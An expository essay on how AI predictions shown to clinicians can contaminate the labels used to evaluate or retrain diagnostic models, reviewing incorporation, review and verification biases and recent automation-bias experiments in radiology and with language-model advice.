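# Labels produced by people who have already seen a model's prediction

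## How a prediction can influence the label used to score it

Developers measure a predictive model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with labels, the recorded answers for the same cases. Suppose a model processes a mammogram and the screen shows "cancer likely". The radiologist sees this while examining the image, agrees, and clicks to confirm. The hospital's software stores "cancer" as the correct answer. The developer later counts the prediction as right because it matches the stored answer, and may also retrain the model on the case. But nobody knows what the radiologist would have written without seeing the prediction. If she would have written "no cancer", the prediction matches the label partly because it influenced her.

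*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a workstation in routine clinical use where radiologists could agree or disagree with the AI output. The project passed their answers to the developer as a preliminary measure of the agreement rate. *Integrating AI into radiology workflow* (Dikici, Bigelow and colleagues, 2020) describes a design for retraining a model that finds brain metastases, tumours that have spread to the brain from elsewhere in the body. Radiologists see the model's marks on the scan and edit or remove them, and a server periodically retrains the model on the edited marks. In a simulated deployment, with the model set to find 90% of true metastases, false detections fell from 14.2 to 9.12 per patient as the number of annotated scans rose from 93 to 217. The simulation compared amounts of data, so it doesn't show whether radiologists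 who had seen the marks produced different labels from those they would have produced on unmarked scans.

### Ground truth, and when people produce it

Practitioners often call the labels they treat as correct the "ground truth". Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, define it more modestly as the best available way to establish the condition that a model assesses. Sometimes the answer is already in the records. The American College of Surgeons built a surgical risk calculator from the data of 1,414,006 patients, and its developers could check each prediction against the deaths and complications that hospitals had recorded. No such record existed for a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, so its developers validated it against the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists per image.

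Fields outside medicine also commonly use expert opinion as ground truth. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), based on interviews with machine-learning engineers, found that teams often have to create their labels, and that labels for a deployed model can arrive after long and unpredictable delays. In many applications, a model's predictions later become training data.

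Developers usually divide their labelled cases into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they hold back to measure its accuracy. In the textbook setup, people fix every label in both sets before the model produces any output. Comparing predictions with such labels is called offline scoring. *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that the usual mathematics of machine learning assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the process that generates the data.

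In online scoring, people produce the label after the model has made its prediction, while the model is in use. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, split intensive-care records into the original training set, a test set, and an "update" set of cases that arrive after deployment. The model in their simulations can change labels only in the update set, so the test labels are unaffected. A real developer has less protection, because anyone monitoring a deployed model must also take test cases from after deployment, when the model may have influenced the labels.

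### The offline condition

A prediction influences a label only if a different output could have changed the label, so a label recorded after the prediction isn't necessarily influenced by it. For a given case, let *m* be any output the model could have produced, and let L(*m*) be the label people would have recorded if the output had been *m*. The case meets the offline condition if L(*m*) is the same for every *m*. For the mammogram, this means that the hospital would have stored the same answer whether the screen had shown "cancer likely" or "cancer unlikely".

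A model's prediction cannot influence labels that people fixed before the model existed. It also cannot influence later labels if it never reaches anyone or anything that shapes them. Hospitals do this in a silent trial, where they run a model on incoming patients and hide its predictions from clinicians. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) states the same requirement for an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. The oracle must have no causal influence on labelling, so its output stays in a protected system until the score is computed. The labellers may see the question but not the oracle's answer. Dai's model never stops learning, so the requirement is compatible with continuous retraining.

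A label can be independent of the model's prediction and still be wrong. Someone who writes "no cancer" on every scan without looking is not influenced by the model, but misses every tumour. Influence can also improve a label. In the pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Of those switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 overturned a right answer. A developer who scored the model against the final answers would have counted it as correct in all 67.

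Observing a single case cannot show whether the condition holds, because the case gets only one output and so reveals only one L(*m*). Comparing cases that got "cancer likely" with cases that got "cancer unlikely" does not help either, because those patients already differed. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes giving each case one of two predictions at random, with equal probability, so that the groups do not differ systematically beforehand, and then testing whether their outcomes differ. If positive outcomes follow one prediction in 10% of cases and the other in 40%, the paper's formula gives a minimum of about 16 cases per group. With 10% and 11%, the minimum is about 7,200. A study would need more cases than these minimums to detect the effect reliably, because at the minimum the expected result only just reaches statistical significance and the test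 would miss the effect about half the time.

A negative result would not prove that the condition holds, either. The test compares group averages, and an output that pushed some labels up and others down could leave those averages unchanged; Gower-Winter and Krempl assume that the effect is uniform across cases. The test also has an ethical limit, because random outputs could endanger patients if shown to doctors who are deciding on treatment, though not if shown to readers of archived scans.

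### Judgment, recording and event

A model's output can influence the label in three ways, and the example of the woman with the mammogram can illustrate all three. Suppose her image shows a faint, ambiguous cluster of spots, which is in fact an early cancer that has not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. How the output influences the label depends on what the developer uses as the label.

If the label is the radiologist's own reading, the prediction influences it by changing her opinion, which is the **judgment route**. With "cancer likely" on the screen, she finds the cluster suspicious and records cancer. She would have recorded a harmless finding for the same breast and image if the screen had shown "cancer unlikely".

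Now suppose the label is any cancer diagnosis in the patient's file within a year. If the model outputs "cancer likely", the radiologist orders a biopsy, a pathologist finds the early cancer, and the diagnosis is recorded in the file. If the model outputs "cancer unlikely", she orders no biopsy, and a year later the file contains no cancer diagnosis. The patient's condition is again the same in both cases, but the output determines whether anyone tests for the cancer. This is the **recording route**, and it can affect the label even if the pathologist has never heard of the model. The same problem arises with laboratory tests. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates the deployment of three models that flag test orders with predictable results. If a clinician cancels an order because of such a flag, there is no result to compare with the prediction.

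In the **event route**, the prediction changes the event that the label records. Suppose the label is whether the woman develops invasive cancer within five years. If the model outputs "cancer likely", a surgeon removes the early cancer, no invasive cancer follows, and the label is "no". If it outputs "cancer unlikely", the cancer keeps growing and the label is "yes". Both outputs would count as wrong, the first because it led to surgery that prevented invasive cancer. A wrong prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. In an example from Adam and colleagues, a model wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die, so the doctors switch to palliative care, which relieves suffering without trying to cure. The patient then dies, and the prediction is scored as correct.

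The remedy depends on the route by which the prediction influenced the label. A second radiologist who has not seen the output can replace an influenced reading, but she cannot supply the result of a biopsy that was never taken or determine how a patient who had surgery would have fared without it. Mathematical models of the problem sometimes combine the routes. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) uses a single probability that a wrong positive prediction becomes the recorded label. It covers both the chance that clinicians follow the prediction and the chance that following it brings about the outcome. This is enough to simulate how a model degrades under retraining, but a hospital that estimated this probability would not know which of the two effects to address.

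Since 2020, researchers have studied predictions that change the outcomes they predict under the name performative prediction. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had earlier argued that any authoritative economic forecast would cause economic activity that altered the outcome it described. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) characterises the field by the potential of a prediction to change reality, which is what happens on the event route. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction of social events is always achievable, however predictions influence the data, but adds that such predictions are often undesirable. On the judgment route, the prediction changes the recorded label but not the event. The same mathematics can describe both routes if the label is treated as the outcome, but agreement between prediction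 and label means something different in each. A forecast that helps bring about a death still matches what happened to the patient, whereas a reading that a radiologist adopted from the model may match only the record.

### How often people defer, and where

A confirmer is a person who sets or approves a label after seeing the prediction, and the unassisted label is the one that person would have given without seeing it. The key quantity for the judgment route is the deference rate, which is how often the confirmer adopts the prediction when the unassisted label would have differed from it. If a radiologist reading alone would have contradicted the model on 100 scans, but she adopts its prediction on 30 of them after seeing it, her deference rate is 30%.

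The deference rate covers only cases where the expert's first estimate differed from the model's advice, and this restriction is easy to overlook. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is the 38 answers that experts wrongly overturned divided by all 560 assisted assessments. In many of those assessments, the advice matched the expert's first estimate, so there was nothing to defer to. The figure also leaves out the 29 switches that turned out well. It is a reasonable measure of harm, but the deference rate in the same experiment must be higher.

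A clinician who defers to a model can have the same acceptance rate as one who independently agrees with it. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) describes a clinician who accepts 95% of an AI system's suggestions without evaluating them, and warns that training on this record would treat every acceptance as an endorsement. Suppose one doctor would have reached the same answer unaided in 95 cases out of 100 and rejects the other five suggestions. Another would have differed in 20 cases but accepts the suggestion in 15 of them. Both accept 95% of suggestions, but their deference rates, the share of their would-be disagreements in which they accepted the suggestion, are 0% and 75%. Distinguishing them requires labels made without seeing the suggestions, which ordinary clinical systems do not collect.

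Clinicians who confirm diagnoses are the first of four groups whose work raises this problem, and reliance on their confirmations is likely to grow. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reported from a European radiology congress that whether radiologists agree with AI findings is to play a key role in monitoring products after they reach the market.

Annotators, who label text or images for training, often start from a model's suggestion and correct it. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), student annotators differed substantially in how many suggested labels they accepted. Annotators can also defer to a model by leaving something unmarked because the model suggested no label for it.

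Hospital alert systems influence labels mainly by changing what gets recorded and whether the predicted event happens. CHARTwatch, which has run at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020, predicts which patients on medical wards will deteriorate. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts. The clinicians had expected 36 of them, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34, and their agreement was associated with what they did next for the patient. Clinicians' opinions of the alerts therefore affect the label through tests and treatments.

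The fourth group are resolvers, the people or bodies who declare how a forecasting question came out. Many questions require little judgment, such as whether an official inflation figure exceeded 3%. Others depend on how the wording is interpreted, such as whether a series of border clashes amounted to the end of a ceasefire. A resolver who knows that a respected model gave the ceasefire a 95% chance of holding is in much the same position as the radiologist with "cancer likely" on the screen. If governments or traders acted on that forecast, it may have affected the ceasefire as well as the ruling.

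## Incorporation bias and review bias in diagnostic research

Medical researchers described this problem long before hospitals used machine learning. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after an optimistic start. They reviewed a series of evaluations and identified two major problems. A test can look better than it is if researchers try it on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, or if they do not keep the interpretation of the test separate from the decision about who has the disease. Ransohoff and Feinstein thought that avoiding these problems might have prevented the disappointment over two tests, carcinoembryonic antigen (a blood marker for cancer) and nitro-blue tetrazolium (a blood test for bacterial infection).

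In diagnostic research, the index test is the test whose accuracy researchers want to measure, and the reference standard is the procedure used to decide whether a patient counts as having the condition. The reference standard therefore supplies the label, and an AI model can be the index test. Researchers usually report accuracy as sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition who test positive, and specificity, the share of patients without it who test negative. Later authors gave separate names to the ways in which an index test and its reference standard can fail to be independent.

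### When the test is part of the answer, or the reader knows it

**Incorporation bias** arises when the index test forms part of the reference standard, and it raises both measured sensitivity and measured specificity. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) cites a study, mainly about another marker, that also reported how well troponin T, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, predicted major cardiac events. Those events included heart attacks, which the researchers defined by a raised troponin T. The same bias can affect an AI model. Suppose a hospital counts a scan as showing cancer when at least two of three readings are positive, and the readings come from two radiologists and a model. If the radiologists disagree on 20 scans out of 100, the model's reading decides the label for those 20, so the model is counted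 as correct on all of them. This happens even if the model's output doesn't influence either radiologist.

**Diagnostic review bias** arises when someone interprets the reference standard knowing the result of the index test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) repeats an example from Ransohoff and Feinstein. A 1975 study compared Doppler ultrasound with venography, an X-ray of the veins, for finding clots in the leg. Nothing in the study indicated that the researchers had read the venograms without knowing the Doppler results. A positive Doppler result could have led them to search the venogram harder for a clot.

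One study of heart failure shows the difference blinding makes. Two cardiologists decided from each patient's chart whether the patient had acute heart failure. They could see the chest X-ray but not the result of the blood test under evaluation. The researchers reported, as a side result, that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues point out that this shows only that the cardiologists gave heart size a lot of weight in their diagnoses.

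Kohn and colleagues treat review bias as a kind of incorporation bias, while Pavlou and colleagues separate the two. Separating them helps when estimating the size of the problem. A written rule fixes how much the index test counts in incorporation, but the effect of diagnostic review bias (an older name for the judgment route) depends on how often readers defer to the index test, which can't be found in the study protocol.

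**Test review bias** is the reverse problem, in which someone interprets the index test knowing the result of the reference standard. It distorts the prediction rather than the label. A radiologist who already knows that a patient has a bladder tumour is more likely to find it on a scan. Pavlou and colleagues, who call this information bias, describe a study that avoided it by having two radiologists read the scans before anyone examined the bladder with a camera. Software that processes an image without access to the diagnosis cannot have this bias. But its developers can introduce a related one if they choose the cutoff for a positive result after seeing which cutoff gives the best figures. They will then probably overestimate accuracy, especially in a small study.

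### When the test decides who gets the reference standard

Reference standards are often invasive or expensive, so doctors use the index test to decide who needs them. **Partial verification bias** arises when patients with a positive index test are more likely to get the reference standard and the study includes only patients who got it.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a heart scan, and 200 of the scans look abnormal. Doctors perform angiography, an X-ray of the coronary arteries that serves as the reference standard, on all 200 and find disease in 100. They also perform it on 80 of the 800 patients with normal scans and find disease in 4. Among these 280 patients, scans were abnormal in 100 of the 104 with disease, a sensitivity of 96%, and normal in 76 of the 176 without it, a specificity of 43%. But if the 80 are typical of the 800, another 36 patients with disease had normal scans and never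 had angiography. Among all 1,000 patients, sensitivity is then 100 out of 140, or 71%, and specificity is 760 out of 860, or 88%.

Real corrections can be just as large. Pavlou and colleagues cite a study of one type of heart scan with an uncorrected sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 13%. After a standard correction, sensitivity fell to 65% and specificity rose to 67%. Like the example above, the correction assumes that verified patients are typical of unverified patients with the same scan result. If doctors sent patients with normal scans to angiography because of worrying symptoms, the correction would overestimate how much disease the scan had missed.

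Kohn and colleagues describe an extreme case, a study of pain in the lower right abdomen as a sign of appendicitis in 1,366 children who had all had their appendix removed. The pain was present in 96% of the children with appendicitis and 95% of those without. The sign looks useless in this group because surgeons rarely operated on a child who did not have it.

**Differential verification bias** arises when patients get different reference standards depending on the result of the index test. Typically, patients with a positive result get an immediate, invasive test, while those with a negative result are followed to see whether the disease appears. The bias occurs only if the two standards would give different results for some patients. For example, a child may have mild appendicitis that would clear up without treatment. If the index test is positive, surgeons operate and find an inflamed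 appendix, and the study counts a true positive. If it is negative, the child goes home and recovers, and the study counts a true negative, so the test is counted as correct either way. The bias can also make a test look less accurate. If a disease becomes detectable only during follow-up, an immediate reference test will miss it and a positive index result will count as a false positive, while follow-up will find it and a negative index result will count as a false negative.

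Researchers can sometimes bound the effect. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Of these, 57 had angiography, and the other 74 had no sign of a clot over a year of follow-up. The estimated share of patients with such scans who had no clot was 91% without the 74 and 96% with them. The researchers concluded that the true figure lay in between, possibly closer to 96%.

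Both kinds of verification bias belong to the recording route. Blinding the person who performs the reference standard therefore does not remove them.

### A discharge diagnosis written with the AI result in the chart

Hospital records often contain no reference standard except the treating doctor's written diagnosis. Suppose a woman arrives at the hospital breathless, a model flags a possible clot on her chest scan, and four days later her doctor writes "pulmonary embolism" in the discharge summary. The flag was in her chart throughout. No rule made the model's output part of the diagnosis, and the doctor did not interpret a separate reference test, so the case fits neither incorporation bias nor diagnostic review bias neatly.

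Kohn and colleagues class such studies under incorporation bias because the doctor probably used the index test to reach the final diagnosis. They add that these studies instead measure how well the test predicts what doctors will diagnose, which can be useful to know but is different from the test's accuracy.

If the clot was large and obvious, the doctor would probably have written the same diagnosis whatever the model's output, so the offline condition would hold. If the scan showed only a doubtful shadow, she might have written "pneumonia" without the flag. The flag could have affected her diagnosis even if she never saw it, because the radiologist may have seen it before writing the scan report, and she may have relied on that report. A researcher who checks only whether the doctor opened the AI result would miss this indirect influence.

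The doctor may also be right to use the output, as the experts in the pathology experiment sometimes were. But a study that uses her diagnosis as the label will score the prediction as correct whether or not she was right to use it.

Sometimes the only available reference standard depends on the test being evaluated. Pavlou and colleagues discuss a study of how well imaging detects a blocked or broken shunt, a tube that drains fluid from around the brain. The reference standard was whether neurosurgeons decided to operate after looking at the same images. Pavlou and colleagues consider this reasonable because no independent standard existed, and the researchers acknowledged that they may have overestimated sensitivity. Similarly, a developer who has only discharge diagnoses could report the model's agreement with doctors who had access to it, but should not call that agreement accuracy.

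### How much the biases inflate accuracy

For a long time, the case against these designs rested mostly on reasoning. In *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy*, Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues (2004) still described the effects as little known. The main way to measure them is to collect many studies of the same test and compare those with a flaw to those without it. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) did this for 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, and only one of the studies had no design deficiency. They left out the meta-analyses that Lijmer and colleagues had used in a similar analysis of 184 studies in 1999, so the two sets of results are independent.

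Both teams measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among patients with the condition divided by the odds among patients without it. For a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, those odds are 4 and 0.25, so the diagnostic odds ratio is 16. A figure of 1.4 below means that studies with the flaw reported diagnostic odds ratios 1.4 times as high, on average, as studies without it. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Pavlou and colleagues presented the two sets of results together.

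| Design flaw | Rutjes and colleagues | Lijmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reading without blinding | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) |
| Index test incorporated in the reference standard | 1.4 (0.7–2.8) | not studied |
| Differential verification | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) |
| Partial verification | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) | 1.0 (0.8–1.3) |

The estimates for incorporation and blinding are modest and very imprecise. For the test with 80% sensitivity and specificity, a ratio of 1.4 would raise both to about 83%, assuming the bias raises them equally. But the interval for incorporation runs from 0.7 to 2.8, which corresponds to a range of 77% to 87%. Only 24 of the 487 studies had this flaw. Lijmer's ratio of 1.3 for unblinded reading would raise the same test to 82%, and its interval only just reaches 1.0. The later intervals are wider partly because Rutjes and colleagues allowed a flaw's effect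 to differ between medical questions, which Lijmer's method did not.

The ratios for blinding may also not measure what a developer needs to know. Rutjes and colleagues counted a study as unblinded if either reader knew the other result, so their figure mixes diagnostic review bias with test review bias. Another 216 studies did not report whether anyone was blinded. The tests ranged from physical signs to laboratory measurements and imaging, and some reference standards depend much less on opinion than others. Rutjes and colleagues warn against ignoring a flaw in a particular study just because it has no clear average effect.

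For partial verification, a ratio near 1 is misleading. In the heart-scan example, the diagnostic odds ratio is 19 among both the verified patients and all 1,000, even though sensitivity drops from 96% to 71%. The errors in sensitivity and specificity cancel out in the odds ratio, so it doesn't reflect the bias.

I would not apply any of these numbers to AI. They come from meta-analyses published by 2002, before modern image-reading models existed, and they average over studies whose readers had very different reasons to trust the index test.

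### How reviewers check for these biases

The usual tool for judging such studies is QUADAS-2, a 2011 revision of a 2003 checklist. Reviewers use it to rate the risk of bias in four areas: how researchers selected patients, how they carried out the index test, how they established the reference standard, and the flow and timing of patients through the study. Reviewers consider whether the people interpreting the index test knew the reference result, and whether the people interpreting the reference standard knew the index result. The second question matters most for a confirmed label. Verification bias comes under flow and timing.

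Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues (2022), in *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews*, examined how reviewers apply QUADAS-2 to AI studies. A quarter of the systematic reviews they found had made no quality assessment. The reviews that used QUADAS-2 covered 423 studies and rated 121 of them (28.6%) at high or unclear risk of bias in the reference standard and 243 (57.5%) in patient selection.

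The 121 combines 48 studies at high risk, by the paper's own total, with others whose risk was unclear, so it is not a count of studies whose labellers had seen the model's output. One review, on detecting tuberculosis in chest X-rays, rated 32 studies at high risk because their reference standard was a person's reading of the X-ray, with no sputum culture to confirm it. Those readers may never have seen a prediction. The totals may also be wrong, since the percentages the paper gives for each type of image imply roughly twice as many high-risk studies.

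The tuberculosis studies have a different problem. A model and a radiologist can both miss the same faint lesion on an X-ray, and the study then scores the model's miss as correct. Kohn and colleagues note that such correlated errors raise both sensitivity and specificity. These errors can occur even when the offline condition holds perfectly, because the radiologist would have missed the lesion whatever the model's output.

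Jayakumar and colleagues called for an AI version of QUADAS. For the reference standard, they wanted researchers to report how many people had read each case, how experienced those readers were and how much they disagreed. They also wanted reviewers to check whether the training labels resembled the test labels. A study could meet all of these sensible demands even if its readers could see the model's output while labeling the cases.

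STARD, a companion checklist, covers what researchers should report, and STARD-AI (2025) extends it to AI tests. Better reporting would help, since many studies leave blinding unclear, but it would not make the labels independent. If readers saw every prediction, the accuracy figure would stay inflated even if the researchers reported this.

### Does blinding make a study unrealistic?

Some clinicians object that blinded reading departs from ordinary practice. A radiologist usually knows the patient's symptoms and earlier test results and uses them to interpret the scan. If researchers withhold that information, they measure her performance in a situation she rarely faces.

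The objection is strong when researchers hide the patient's history from the person interpreting the index test, because that changes what they are measuring. It is much weaker against blinding the person who sets the label. Doctors use a test by combining its result with everything else they know about the patient, but evaluating the test requires comparing it with an answer it did not help to produce. Both can happen in the same study if the treating doctor sees the model's output and acts on it while someone else establishes the reference diagnosis without it. That person can still have the history, the examination and the other tests, as the cardiologists in the heart-failure study did. Only the result under evaluation and anything that would reveal it have to stay hidden.

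The same reply applies to studies of doctors working with AI. A study of whether radiologists diagnose better with a model than without it has to show them the model's output. The index test is then the radiologist's assisted reading, and it needs a reference standard that depends on neither the radiologist nor the model.

The objection is harder to answer for conditions with no independent standard, such as the shunt failures. If the model's output is informative, hiding it from the people who set the labels makes some labels worse. A perfect model scored against blind readers who are wrong in 10% of cases would appear to be 90% accurate. Letting the readers see the output would raise that figure, but it would also raise a poor model's figure if they deferred to it. In general, according to Kohn and colleagues, errors in the reference standard make a test look worse than it is if they are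 independent of the test's errors, and better if the test shares them. A blind reading is therefore more likely to understate a good model's accuracy than overstate it, unless the readers tend to make the same mistakes as the model even without seeing its output.

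## How far a displayed prediction moves clinicians' judgments

Several research groups have recently shown clinicians AI suggestions, some of them wrong, and recorded what the clinicians decided. This comes closer to measuring how often readers defer to a result they have seen, which the older studies of diagnostic tests did not measure.

### Anchoring, automation bias and justified updating

Suppose a radiologist would have written "no cancer" but writes "cancer" after seeing a model's output. One possible cause is **anchoring**, in which a value seen first pulls a later judgment toward it. If the screen shows "70% risk" before she opens the scan, she may settle on a higher estimate than if it had shown 20%, regardless of where the number came from. Another is **automation bias**, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system does not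 flag. She may also have changed her answer for a good reason, because a reliable model's output is evidence she should take into account.

Bayes' rule gives how far a clinician should change her estimate after seeing a model's prediction. Suppose she puts the chance of cancer at 30% from the scan alone, and the model flags 90% of cancers and 10% of healthy scans. A flag is then nine times as likely on a cancer as on a healthy scan, so it multiplies her odds of 3 to 7 by nine. The new odds are 27 to 7, a probability of 79%, and she is right to change her answer. This assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to hers. If the model flagged the scan because of the same misleading shadow that had already worried her, the flag is weaker evidence and she should change her estimate less.

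The offline condition fails in all of these cases, but the distinction still matters to a hospital, which would want its doctors to keep learning from a good model without following its mistakes.

Researchers can't tell from records of ordinary use whether clinicians agree with a good model because they follow it blindly or because they check the case themselves, since both lead to mostly the same answers. They therefore deliberately show clinicians wrong suggestions on cases whose correct answers are known. If clinicians choose the suggested answer more often than they would have without the suggestion, the suggestion caused the increase, because the image supports a different answer.

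Following a wrong suggestion can be reasonable. A reader who has seen a system get ten cases right has some reason to trust it on an ambiguous eleventh. Studies that plant errors show how much a suggestion influences readers when the evidence points the other way, but whether that influence is excessive depends on how reliable the readers had reason to think the system was.

To separate automation bias from a general susceptibility to advice, researchers have to vary the advice's apparent source. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that attributed the same incorrect advice either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias is therefore probably not specific to machines.

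### Wrong marks and missing marks on medical images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories mean greater suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

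Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the displayed suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

These gaps include both the harm done by wrong suggestions and the help given by correct ones, though they are often taken to show only the harm. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these readings with readings done without AI. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly without AI, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 points, which is two thirds of the answers they would have got right. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 20 points, or half of those answers.

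In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) included unaided readings and used real mistakes made by a commercial product. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. They read each scan once with the software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The software had marked something harmless as an aneurysm on ten of the scans.

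The three inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such findings as certainly not an aneurysm without the software, but only 7 with it. The three moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, a drop that could be due to chance, and the three very experienced readers gave that rating to 19 both times.

At least 12 of the inexperienced readers' 19 confident ratings therefore disappeared, but this doesn't make their deference rate 63%, because a reader who moved from "certainly not present" to "likely not present" would still have recorded no aneurysm. When Kim and colleagues reduced the ratings to yes or no, the inexperienced readers' specificity fell from 81% to 66% with the software, though in so small a study the fall could be chance. The software also helped them find every aneurysm, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%.

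The absence of a mark can influence readers too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study published in July 2026 by a team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined 60 mammography cases, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases, 0.44 with the tool compared with 0.47 without it.

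These figures give a rough deference rate. A reader who would have found one of these cancers without the tool would have disagreed with it. Readers found about 71 in 100 without the tool and 39 in 100 with it, so they gave up roughly 32 of every 71 disagreements, or 45%. The estimate is crude because it relies on medians and because readers would have changed some answers on a second reading even without the tool.

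On healthy breasts that the tool had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. The low starting figure means that readers working alone already found most of these cases suspicious, so they and the tool were making the same mistakes. Readers may have improved with the tool because low scores on its marks reassured them. The tool showed any region that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion of cancer. In one healthy case with scores of 35, 35 and 10, six readers marked a false finding without the tool and only two did with it.

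### Written cases and advice from language models

Clinicians can check a suggestion against more evidence when they have a full set of notes than when they have a single image. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues. Hospital clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. They had the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI, 75.9% with predictions from a standard model and 61.7% with predictions from a systematically biased one.

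The loss of about 11 points is a cleaner measure of harm than the mammography gaps, because Jabbour and colleagues measured it against unaided performance. The difference in performance between good and bad advice was also much smaller, at about 14 points compared with 37 to 60 in the mammography experiment. The extra information may explain the smaller difference, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

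*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and were free to consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. For one group, the researchers had put clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician, and the group exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Sánchez points out that the trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

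### Residents who rate a breast image and choose a plan

A radiologist reading a breast image also recommends what to do next, and AI advice may affect the recommendation more than the reading. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional cases written by ChatGPT and checked by two radiologists. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk that either suited the case or was deliberately misleading. Residents chose a BI-RADS category and, separately, a plan such as biopsy or annual screening.

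The ten early-stage residents chose the right plan in 77.3% of cases with a suitable estimate and 45.3% of cases with a misleading one. Their accuracy on the category fell less, from 57.3% to 38.7%. The ten advanced residents' accuracy barely changed on either measure.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also report that when residents had chosen the right category despite a misleading estimate, 19.4% still chose a plan that followed the estimate. They say the reverse, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations, but that figure doesn't fit their own totals. With misleading estimates, residents chose the right plan 101 times and the right category 93 times, so a right plan with a wrong category must have been the more common mismatch. The 19.4% is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because some residents would have chosen the wrong plan anyway. The larger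 fall in the accuracy of early-stage residents' plans is better evidence that the advice affected their plans more than their choice of category.

The aneurysm study supports the same conclusion. Inexperienced readers recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 findings when the software's false marks were on the screen, compared with 9 when they were not. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up on a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. In a hospital, such a radiologist could record her honest opinion, but the prediction could still affect which diagnoses later appeared in the patient's file, by the recording route.

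In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten residents each rate 223 breasts unaided. Four weeks later, the residents saw the same images again, along with their own earlier ratings and the output of commercial software. They changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%), and the changes followed the software. When it reported high suspicion, residents raised 63 ratings and lowered 3. When it reported no findings, they lowered 67 and raised 12. The software's influence is much harder to interpret because the study planted no errors in its output.

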